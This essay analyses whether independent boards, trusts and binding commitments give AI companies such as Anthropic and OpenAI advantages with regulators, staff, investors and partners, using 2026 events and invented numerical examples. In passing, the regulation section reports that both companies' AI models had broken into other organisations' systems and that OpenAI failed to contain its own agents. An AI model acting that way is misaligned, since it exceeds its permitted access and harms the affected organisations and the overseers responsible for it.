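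Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Fable after Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". He accepted filters, early access and reports of misuse. None of these involves Anthropic's trust, and a founder-controlled company could have offered them just as quickly. A promise of oversight by independent directors is of little use to an official worried about a specific flaw.

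### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating leading AI companies by September 2026. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the probe to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

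Of the leading developers, these two have the most elaborate outside checks. The checks did not prevent the commission's inquiry, but they probably did not prompt it either. Both companies' models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, which is reason enough for a consumer protection agency to ask questions.

Both companies had also published accounts of what went wrong. Anthropic discovered most of its incidents by searching its own records, and a company that never looked would have had less to disclose. If officials concentrate on whoever reports problems, a company whose board insists on candour will face more investigations, at least until rivals are legally required to report too. But an agency may punish a company far more severely for a problem it hid. The FTC had not announced any penalties when it sent its demands, so this case does not show which effect is larger.

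Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could face "disproportionate regulatory action". The supply-chain designation fits that description, and the June order may too. But California sued OpenAI, not Anthropic, and at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. With so few companies, each involved in different incidents, it is hard to tell whether officials have treated any of them disproportionately because of its governance.

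### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has come closest to promising lighter supervision in return for commitments. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The Commission has told companies that those that sign the code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, and that those that comply another way may receive more requests for information.

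OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta and Musk's xAI, both controlled by their founders, responded differently from each other. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals most directly with dangerous models.

That chapter also contains the code's main governance requirement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how well the company manages severe risks and must have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. The company decides who does the assessment and how. This does not require a board that can overrule the founder, so xAI can comply without changing who holds power.

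A company with an active board might still find compliance easier. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheaper and less disruptive than model audits, because auditors have established methods for auditing governance. They also relay a concern that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. In December 2025 they found little evidence that internal or outside reviews covered the whole company's governance at any frontier developer, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

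By December 2026, the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, which is too short a time to tell whether it treats companies that signed the code more leniently. If it does, they benefit because they signed, regardless of who controls them.

### When everyone has to have a check

New laws can also remove a company's lead over its competitors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy and endorsed the bill before it passed. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had also published frameworks of some kind by then, so the law required little change from them and gave Anthropic no great advantage. Newer California laws on companion chatbots and chatbot-enabled toys regulate products, which a trust does not make safer.

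A law requiring outside audits would matter more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to add independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. In the earlier worked example, a board veto did not pay for itself once the buyer could rely on an audit. An audit law would let buyers rely on audits of every lab. Customers would be safer with all of them and would have less reason to pay extra to one with an independent board.

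The company that had audits first would keep some lead for a while. Its staff would know how to work with auditors, and its rivals might have to delay products while they caught up. The lead would be largest if the law were hard to comply with and gave companies little time to prepare. Legislators usually allow a transition period, which would shrink the lead.

The White House Accord, signed on 29 September 2026, could have a similar effect without a law. Its signatories included Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They promised "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*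 (2026).

The accord gives founder-controlled companies little that would count as checked governance. SpaceX and Meta have promised some of the features that distinguish companies with such governance, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. An auditor may have no power to block a decision, and a committee of SpaceX's board could not remove Musk.

An accord like this may still shrink the commercial lead of companies with strong checks. A purchasing manager who sees that every large supplier has an auditor and a safety committee may not ask what powers each committee has. The harder it is for outsiders to tell strong checks from weak ones, the more the accord helps companies with weak ones.

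### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI so that governments will impose rules it can afford to follow and smaller companies cannot.

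Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer about startups, but it does not address larger rivals, which a rule could burden more than it burdens Anthropic. In the invented example, a lab that has already paid for audits gains from a law that costs each of its rivals 80, even if it sincerely believes the law is necessary. Officials can infer little from the lab's support, because it would support the law out of either sincere belief or self-interest.

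Michael Hiltzik, a business columnist, thinks the big AI companies want rules that are too weak, whereas Sacks thought Anthropic wanted rules that were too heavy. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a summary of one of Hiltzik's columns describes the system of regulation the companies proposed as "tantamount to self-regulation".

If Sacks is right, a company with strong checks can profit by turning its own standards into law. Hiltzik fears that the rules will require so little that large companies of every kind can meet them, which would give a company that already had strong checks almost no advantage. The laws and agreements described above look more like what Hiltzik fears, since companies as different as Anthropic and xAI could accept much of what they require.

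A company's influence over the rules does not seem to depend on its governance either. Musk and Zuckerberg signed the accord on the same terms as Amodei. A few months earlier, the same administration had tried to shut Amodei's company out of military work. A founder with political connections and a large business can get officials' attention without limiting his own power.

Officials would learn more from a company that supported a rule it could not yet meet. OpenAI's request for independent audits and shutdown controls comes closer to this than most lobbying, because the Hugging Face attack had just shown how badly OpenAI contained its own agents. But by then OpenAI also needed to look cooperative, and its foundation's board had no obvious role in the request.

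## Recruiting and keeping staff

If independent boards and binding commitments bring AI companies any commercial benefit, hiring is a likely place to find it. A researcher deciding whether to join a company has more reason than most customers to ask who can overrule its leaders. She may spend years there, and the company keeps what she adds to its models even if she later resigns in protest. Many of the people these companies want to hire also worry about the dangers of AI.

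### How a lasting purpose could save money

People who share an employer's purpose may accept lower pay, or stay when a rival offers more. A binding structure could strengthen this effect by giving them reason to believe the company will keep its purpose after the next funding round.

The economist Patrick Francois argued in *'Public Service Motivation' as an Argument for Government Provision* (2000) that employees who care about the result of their work will put in extra effort for it only if the owner cannot respond by cutting costs elsewhere and keeping the difference. Like the Glaeser-Shleifer model of nonprofits, this argument supports limits on what owners can earn more directly than it supports an outside veto.

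Suppose a researcher would give up $200,000 a year to work for a company whose purpose she believes in, and plans to stay for four years. (These figures are invented.) She thinks that in each year after the first there is a 20 percent chance that the company will abandon the purpose for good. Over the four years, the purpose is then worth

$200,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³) ≈ $590,000

to her. If an independent board cut the yearly risk to 5 percent, the same sum would come to about $742,000. The board is therefore worth about $152,000 to her, or $38,000 a year, while the purpose without the board is worth almost four times as much. A founder-controlled company can have a purpose too. She can also resign if the company changes course, so she needs the board mainly to protect her unvested shares and the work she would leave behind.

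Lower pay alone would not make a large AI company much richer. If 5,000 employees who each cost $600,000 a year accepted 10 percent less, the company would save $300 million a year, less than half a percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Keeping a few researchers who improve the next model could be worth far more.

### What studies of other workers found

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, hired people for short jobs on two online marketplaces and told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility. In one experiment, those who received the message asked for 44 percent less pay for the same job. The best performers were willing to give up the most pay.

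*Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019) reports an experiment in which Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a firm and advertised jobs to more than 1,100 job seekers, varying the wage and whether the advertisement described the work as socially oriented. The social description brought in 25 percent more applicants, about as many as a 36 percent wage increase would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and more accurately.

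*The Sustainability Wage Gap*, by Krueger, Metzger and Wu, uses Swedish records that match employees with their employers. Workers in more environmentally sustainable sectors earned roughly a tenth less than similar workers elsewhere, and the gap was larger for highly skilled workers. The workers were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the work or in the people who choose it.

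These results support the idea that purpose attracts staff, but they cast doubt on the claim that a company gains by binding itself. Workers in both experiments responded to a few sentences from an employer that had made no binding commitment. If a message is enough to attract staff, a founder-controlled company can send one too. The experiments may understate the value of a commitment, though, because the jobs were short and gave the employer little time to abandon its purpose.

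Workers seem to care whether an employer is sincere. In an experiment by Cassar and Meier, people put in less effort when a firm's charitable giving looked like a way to get more work out of them. Letting outside trustees enforce a company's mission could be useful evidence of sincerity, because a company that uses its mission only for recruitment has little reason to accept that check.

### Who moves where

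The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees of leading AI companies were still there after two years. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives later figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The article reports how many people each company hired for every one who left, and where people who left DeepMind went in the year to August 2026.

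| Company | Who can overrule its leaders | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure in 2025 (Zeki) | Share of DeepMind's leavers (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board that the trust partly elects | 80% | 22 | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Google's management | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | – |
| OpenAI | A board that a nonprofit appoints | 67% | 5.7 | 14% |
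| Meta | Nobody, while Zuckerberg keeps his votes | 64% | 3 | 21% |

Anthropic leads in every column, but the other companies' ranking has little to do with governance. OpenAI's nonprofit had strong formal power over its leaders, yet OpenAI kept its staff only slightly better than Meta did. DeepMind nearly matched Anthropic without any outside trustees. It had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google had refused by 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. In the latest figures, more of the people who left DeepMind went to Meta, which is controlled by its founder, than to OpenAI.

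SignalFire's retention figures have some weaknesses. The Meta figure covers the whole company because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn profile, and xAI was too new to include. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's rivals used strict non-compete agreements as well as high pay to keep researchers, which may inflate DeepMind's 78 percent retention rate. Engineers' moves between companies may also partly reflect company size, since a larger company has more people who could leave.

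Hires per departure can also mislead, because growth alone raises the ratio. If two companies each lose 10 percent of their employees in a year, but one grows by 150 percent and the other by 30 percent, the first makes 16 hires per departure and the second makes 4. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152 percent for Anthropic and about 97 percent for OpenAI. If those rates held in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. Growth explains part of the difference between the ratios, but Anthropic still seems considerably better at keeping people.

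Neither the trust nor the Responsible Scaling Policy can have attracted the employees in SignalFire's figure for Anthropic. They joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and Anthropic introduced both measures later in 2023. The measures may have given some of them a reason to stay. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when they joined, but a company of that kind is accountable only to its shareholders.

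SignalFire attributed Anthropic's retention to its culture, the freedom it gives researchers, flexible working and engineers' fondness for Claude. Its next report, SignalFire (2026), gave no retention figures for individual laboratories, so it cannot show whether Anthropic kept its lead. It found that the AI laboratories were becoming more like large technology companies in how they divide staff between functions. If Anthropic's advantage comes from an unusual culture, growth may weaken that advantage even if its governance stays the same.

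Anthropic doesn't seem to draw on a separate group of unusually mission-minded candidates. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, listed the companies from which Anthropic and OpenAI recruit most. All six on Anthropic's list, headed by Google and Meta, also appear on OpenAI's. People from the same employer can still differ in what they want, but the overlap suggests the two laboratories compete for many of the same people.

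### Meta's offers and Anthropic's shares

In summer 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began recruiting for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and often approached researchers himself. Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. OODA Loop reported that Dario Amodei refused to match such offers because doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that he said his employees were staying anyway.

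Zuckerberg's memo introducing the unit named 11 recruits. Seven came from OpenAI and one, who had previously spent years at Meta, came from Anthropic. Some imbalance is unsurprising because OpenAI was much larger, but the gap suggests that Anthropic's staff were harder to poach. Benjamin Mann, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said on a podcast that colleagues turned Meta down because they thought they could affect humanity's future at Anthropic, but could at best make money at Meta.

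Mann had an obvious interest in crediting the mission, and staying was also becoming very profitable. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September and $350 billion in November, according to Observer. Ignoring dilution, $1 million of stock in March was worth about $5.7 million by November. Employees who turned down Meta's cash may have stayed for the mission, because they expected the shares to rise, or both.

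Anthropic also let staff cash in some of this wealth. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* described a 2025 buyback in which people with at least two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their shares, for at most $2 million each. The service requirement gave newer employees a reason to stay until the next buyback.

The DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan gave similar reasons for the departures there: large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of pre-IPO stock in OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers had also lost some freedom. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers, and one former engineer said people who had joined a research laboratory were "suddenly" building products for Google.

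Other scientists have been willing to accept lower salaries for the freedom to publish. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers who let researchers publish tended to offer less money. A laboratory can let its researchers publish without giving outsiders any power over its management.

Colleagues also matter in recruiting and keeping staff. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. He moved four months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. All seven of Anthropic's founders are also still at the company. People who join because they trust the founders may not ask what would happen if the trustees disagreed with the founders.

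The founders' pledge to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, reported by The Straits Times, may reassure staff more than the trust does, because it leaves the founders less to gain from abandoning the mission. The limit on profits plays a similar role in the theory of nonprofits. But the pledge reassures staff only as far as they expect the founders to keep it, and a founder with sole control of a company could make the same pledge.

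### What people said when they left OpenAI

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Leike said the team had struggled to get what it needed. He joined Anthropic later in May 2024, according to Time.

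Leike's departure from OpenAI is probably the clearest case of an AI company losing a valued researcher over a weak commitment. OpenAI had made a specific promise of computing power, and Leike, who relied on it, left for a competitor. However, the case shows the harm of letting staff down more clearly than the benefit of an independent board. OpenAI's nonprofit board could in principle have insisted on the computing power, and a founder who simply honoured the promise might have kept Leike.

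Two of OpenAI's co-founders also moved to Anthropic in 2024. John Schulman said he wanted to focus on making AI systems behave as people intend and to do more technical work alongside people who shared his interests. He added that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. He left Anthropic about six months later, although its trust was still in place. Durk Kingma said that Anthropic's approach to AI matched his beliefs and that he looked forward to working with former colleagues. Neither man mentioned the trust when he announced his move.

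Employees rarely credit the trust in public. One exception is Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, who regards the company's governance as a crucial asset. He told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that Anthropic would put safety ahead of profit and that he agreed with this. His comments show that at least one senior engineer valued the arrangement, but not that he joined because of it.

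Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have mattered to staff, some of whom repeatedly told a critic that it would hold the company to its commitments. They presumably found this reassuring themselves. If many staff had resigned after February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, that would have been good evidence that binding commitments keep staff.

No such wave of departures became public. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned about two weeks before the new policy took effect and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he did not tie his departure to the pledge. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic covers 2025, so it cannot show whether departures rose by a smaller amount after the change. Staff who disliked the change also had a strong financial reason to stay until the stock-market listing.

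### Staff who object

A company can recruit some people at lower pay because of their principles, but a resignation at Anthropic suggests that the same principles can also lead them to quit publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up money to go.

Employees who object to a project can make a company lose business even if they don't resign. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. Staff had this influence even though Google's founders had formal control of the company through supervoting shares.

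An independent board might reduce such conflicts if employees trusted it to hear their objections. But it might also raise expectations it cannot meet. If trustees stay silent, employees who were told that the trustees protect the mission may feel more betrayed than employees at a company that never promised such protection.

Founder-controlled companies also have trouble keeping people. By February 2026, six of xAI's 12 founders had left. They gave various reasons, and some wanted to start their own companies, so Musk's control may not have been the main cause. Still, when a founder can ignore every colleague, they have few ways to influence the company except by leaving.

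Many leading researchers seem comfortable with founder control at companies they found themselves. A company with a strong board cannot easily offer them as much freedom as running their own laboratory. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which Nolan reported was worth $5.1 billion. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop.

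### A vote for employees

Anthropic's Class E shares have no financial value, but they give employees other than the founders votes on a few matters. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the votes would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) described them as votes on "specified protections".

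Anthropic planned to authorise these shares only when it completed its listing in November 2026, so they cannot explain its earlier success in hiring, unless some recruits had heard about them that autumn.

A single employee's vote will almost never decide anything, and she cannot sell her voting share. A recruit might still value belonging to a group whose agreement the company's leaders sometimes need. Employees already have informal power because they can leave together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, but a formal vote lets them object without quitting.

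Whether the share makes the mission safer depends on whom the recruit trusts. If founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz concludes, a recruit who relies on the trustees should see the employees' vote as a weakness, while one who thinks the engineers understand the dangers better may prefer it. Mowshowitz regards the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The safety researcher Paul Christiano was one of its first members but has since left, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, now chairs it. According to KSL, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. A safety researcher might therefore reasonably have more confidence in her colleagues.

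A recruit would also have to consider how long her vote will last. The Class E shares end when the founders' share does, which is some time after too few founders remain, so a young recruit could lose her vote soon after the leaders she joined are gone.

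## Investors, partners and rivals: what a commitment is worth in a negotiation

A company that sells shares to the public has to explain who will control it, and investors who dislike the arrangement can pay less for the shares. Share prices might therefore reflect governance in a way that sales figures don't, because someone investing millions in a company has more reason to read its charter than a business buying a subscription does. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026, five months apart, with quite different governance.

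### Two record listings

Elon Musk held about 82.4 percent of SpaceX's votes after its listing, according to the German stock-market article *SpaceX Aktie* (2026). Anthropic's investors bought into a company whose founders cast 50.1 percent of general votes and whose trust, by Anthropic's count, elects most of the board.

The Anthropic figures in the table come mainly from Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026), with the December price from UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. The SpaceX figures come from CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, finanzen.at's *SpaceX Stock Is Trading Below Its $135 IPO Price* (2026) and a second German article, *SpaceX Aktie* (2026). Both totals that include the underwriters' extra shares come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal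 after record listing*.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 19 November 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Offer price | $83, above a range of $70 to $78 | $135, fixed in advance |
| Money raised | $81.3 billion ($93.5 billion with extra shares) | $75 billion ($85.7 billion with extra shares) |
| First trade | $111.50, 34% above the offer price | $150, 11% above |
| First fall below the offer price | 24 November, the fourth trading day | 16 July at the close, after about a month |
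| Price in early December | $121.04 on 3 December, 46% above | About $135 on 2 December |

Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. Two weeks later they had gained far more than SpaceX's had in almost six months. But SpaceX's shares also rose sharply at first, reaching $225.64, 67 percent above their offer price, before falling back. The comparison favors Anthropic because its shares have had less time to fall.

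The offer prices are also hard to compare. Companies normally publish a price range and adjust it as orders come in, as Anthropic did. SpaceX set a single price from the start, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Roadshow Launches at Fixed Price* (2026), so strong demand could not push its price above a range. The research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half of what the company was asking, but investors still bought the shares.

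The businesses also have little in common, since SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet as well as AI, while Anthropic depends almost entirely on Claude. Market conditions probably worked against Anthropic, because American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows on its first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). An analyst in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) attributed some of the demand for its shares to scarcity, as investors did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. The same article included an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year. These funds have to buy the shares in their index regardless of a company's governance.

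Anthropic's listing combined outside trustees with a founder majority. If investors had paid less than expected, nobody could have told whether the trustees or the founder majority had put them off, even if the two businesses had matched perfectly.

Share prices also move too much to reveal a modest effect. Anthropic's shares fell 36 percent, from $115.10 on their first day to $73.85 six days later, and then rose 65 percent to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The trust and the founder share stayed the same throughout. If the trust had lowered the offer price by 1 percent, Anthropic and its selling founders would have received about $810 million less, a large cost for a governance check. But the difference would have been only 83 cents a share, too little to notice among price swings of this size.

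Sellers gave up about $13.9 billion because they sold 980 million shares at $83 each and the stock closed that day at $97.17. The bankers' cautious pricing therefore cost them much more than any plausible discount for governance.

News reports attributed the November slump to stretched valuations, the cost of data centres, rising interest rates and competition from cheaper models. Some analysts also criticised the underwriters for using their option on extra shares almost immediately instead of keeping it to support the price. None of these explanations involves the trust or the founders' votes. Insiders can sell more of their shares from 15 December, so the next large price move may also be unrelated to governance.

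### What investors seemed to want

Investment managers asked Todd Underwood, a former Anthropic engineering leader, little about governance. He thought the company's willingness to put safety ahead of money might deter some investors, according to The Irish Times. If it did, there were plenty of other investors. Paul Abrahimzadeh, an investor, found the layers of control hard to follow but still told the newspaper: "You have to own it. The question is at what price?"

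The Council of Institutional Investors wrote a letter expressing concern about Musk's dominant voting control of SpaceX, but said it would "wait and see" how Anthropic's structure worked out. This is about the only sign that organised investors gave Anthropic's mixed structure more credit than pure founder control. The credit was small, since the council also criticised the Anthropic founders' votes, and its letter did not stop SpaceX from raising $75 billion.

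PitchBook, which researches private companies, gave Anthropic 8.0 out of 10 for "governance optionality" in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (9 June 2026). Governance made up a fifth of the overall score, which was 8.2 for Anthropic and 4.8 for OpenAI. PitchBook expected the prospectus to move Anthropic's governance score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of any category. A drop to 5.5 would have lowered Anthropic's overall score to 7.7, still far above OpenAI's.

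PitchBook's score is a poor measure of how much investors value checks. PitchBook credited Anthropic for being a single company, simpler than OpenAI's group of entities, and listed founder control and the future of the trust as open questions. "Optionality" usually means freedom to change course, which is nearly the opposite of a binding commitment. The score also predates the founder share, so it describes the company under a structure that was never offered to stock market investors.

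The same note put Anthropic's private valuation at about 20 times its annualised revenue, OpenAI's at 26 to 34 times and that of xAI, which its founder controls, at 78 times. This is a crude comparison. Small companies often have high multiples because investors are paying for future growth, and xAI's figure came from its merger with another of Musk's companies. I would not conclude that investors prefer founder control, but the figures certainly don't show that they pay extra for checks on founders.

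OpenAI is the clearest case of a governance check making capital more expensive. The 2024 investment in the company would turn into debt if it did not convert, and a March 2025 funding round led by SoftBank could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its legal form by the end of the year. SoftBank paid in full once the conversion had removed the cap on investors' profits, although the foundation still chose the board. This supports the view that investors had objected mostly to the cap.

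Anthropic never capped its investors' returns, which may be why its trust had no visible effect on its cost of capital. The trust may have had a small effect in either direction, but the listing contains no evidence that it brought in money a founder-controlled Anthropic could not have raised.

### The clause that could shut Microsoft out

Until 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit board could deny Microsoft, the company's largest partner, access to a new system by deciding that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received the right to use its technology, but only technology short of AGI. It could keep using those older models after the board's decision.

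OpenAI presented the clause as a way to protect its mission by keeping the most powerful technology out of a commercial partner's hands. The clause also gave OpenAI something to bargain with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Microsoft expected its licence to be worth 100, including 60 from models built after AGI, and saw a 20 percent chance that the board would declare AGI. Its expected loss from the clause would have been 12, so it would have made concessions worth up to 12 to remove it. If Microsoft had been sure the board would never dare to declare AGI, it would have conceded nothing.

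The board might not have dared to declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, because OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's data centres and Microsoft would almost certainly have gone to court. The Information also reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. If so, the board had much less discretion than the public description suggested. But Microsoft could take the threat seriously without believing that the directors were selfless. A declaration would have freed OpenAI from an expensive partner, so it would have served the company's commercial interest as well as the directors' duty to the mission.

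The October 2025 restructuring weakened the clause considerably. An independent panel of experts now had to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI, subject to safety conditions. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until 2030 or until the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft also received its 27 percent stake, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

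In return, OpenAI got Microsoft's consent to the restructuring. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies. The clause probably helped OpenAI get these terms, though it is impossible to say how much. Microsoft had leverage too, because OpenAI could not restructure without it and risked losing much of SoftBank's money if the restructuring was late.

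Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, so a declaration of AGI could no longer end the payments.

This is the best example of a governance check strengthening an AI company's hand against a partner. It also complicates the claim that such checks are commercially worthwhile because they are binding, since OpenAI profited from this one largely by giving it up. The clause could protect the mission only if OpenAI refused to trade it away. A partner that has seen a company give up one such protection can reasonably ask what the company would accept in exchange for another.

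### Partners without votes

Anthropic has taken billions from Amazon and Google without giving either of them ordinary votes. Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, and the New York Times reported from court filings that it had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. According to Financial Express's account of the prospectus, strategic partners hold mainly Class N shares, which carry no ordinary votes but generally become voting shares if the partner transfers them to an unrelated buyer.

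An advocate of checks could say that this shows strength. The two cloud companies bought a share of Anthropic's profits but no formal say over its conduct, so they cannot vote to stop it from selling Claude through a competitor.

But Amazon and Google had their own reasons to avoid votes. Competition authorities were looking closely at big technology companies' investments in AI developers, and a stake that carries control is much easier to treat as a merger. Britain's competition regulator examined both investments in 2024 and took no further action on Google's after concluding that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The two investors are also rivals, so Anthropic could use each one's interest to bargain with the other, and neither would have wanted the other to have votes. A founder-controlled company could have made the same deal if two rich rivals had wanted to invest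 in it.

Investors can have influence without votes. PitchBook described Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest investors and the largest companies through which it earns revenue, so either could hurt it badly without voting on anything. Amazon did not need a board seat to give its warning about Claude's safeguards, which preceded the export order of June 2026.

Anthropic, the AI company best known for limits on its leaders, depends for computing power on SpaceX, a competitor whose founder can decide on his own whether to keep serving it. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic apparently judged that the computing power was worth the risk, and many of its customers presumably reason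 the same way about their own suppliers.

### Musk's offer for OpenAI

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The offer went to the nonprofit, which was then planning to give up its control of the business. Altman publicly turned it down within hours. The board rejected it unanimously four days later, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale.

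A board without shareholders to satisfy can refuse a large sum more easily than an ordinary board can. OpenAI's directors owed a duty to the mission, and no investor could sue them for turning down a high price. This fits the research on takeover defences, but Musk's control of SpaceX would protect that company from an unwanted bid even more completely. Altman and the directors also agreed on rejecting Musk's bid, so the refusal does not show that the board could have stopped Altman from selling.

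Musk's bid may have had more effect on the price of the restructuring. OpenAI had to compensate the nonprofit for whatever control it gave up, and two attorneys general would check whether the compensation was fair. A public offer of $97.4 billion made a much lower figure hard to defend. The foundation ended up with 26 percent of a company that investors valued at about $500 billion, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. OpenAI's valuation had risen steeply since the bid, so the bid explains little of that value. Still, a founder who owned the company outright would not have had to show any official that the price was fair.

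### When the other side has to accept

These cases fit a simple rule. Let V be what the other side would gain from a deal without the company's condition, and O what it would gain from its best alternative. If the condition costs it c, it accepts only if

V − c ≥ O

The other side will therefore accept a condition only if it costs them no more than V − O, the value of the deal minus the value of their next-best choice. If a deal is worth 100 to a partner and its next-best choice is worth 40, the partner will accept a condition that costs it up to 60. If its next-best choice is worth 95, a condition that costs it more than 5 ends the talks. In that case, convincing the partner that the company is committed doesn't help, because the partner just stops negotiating sooner.

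Microsoft's position was like the one with the gap of 60, since it had invested heavily in OpenAI and built products on its models. The Pentagon's was closer to the one with the gap of 5 when it rejected Anthropic's two restrictions, since three other suppliers were willing to sell on its terms.

When the gap is large, it matters whether a partner believes the company will keep its commitment. A partner that needs the deal but expects the company to back down will wait, unless the board has left the chief executive no power to concede, as in Schelling's example. AI companies' partners have some reason to wait, because they have seen OpenAI trade away its AGI clause and Anthropic drop its pledge to pause.

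Under the same rule, a company's governance may look like a source of its bargaining power when it is actually a result. Investors in 2026 badly wanted shares in leading AI companies and had few to choose from, so V − O was large for them. They accepted Musk's near-total control at SpaceX and, five months later, a trust and a founder majority at Anthropic. A company with a product that everyone wants can impose almost any governance on its investors.

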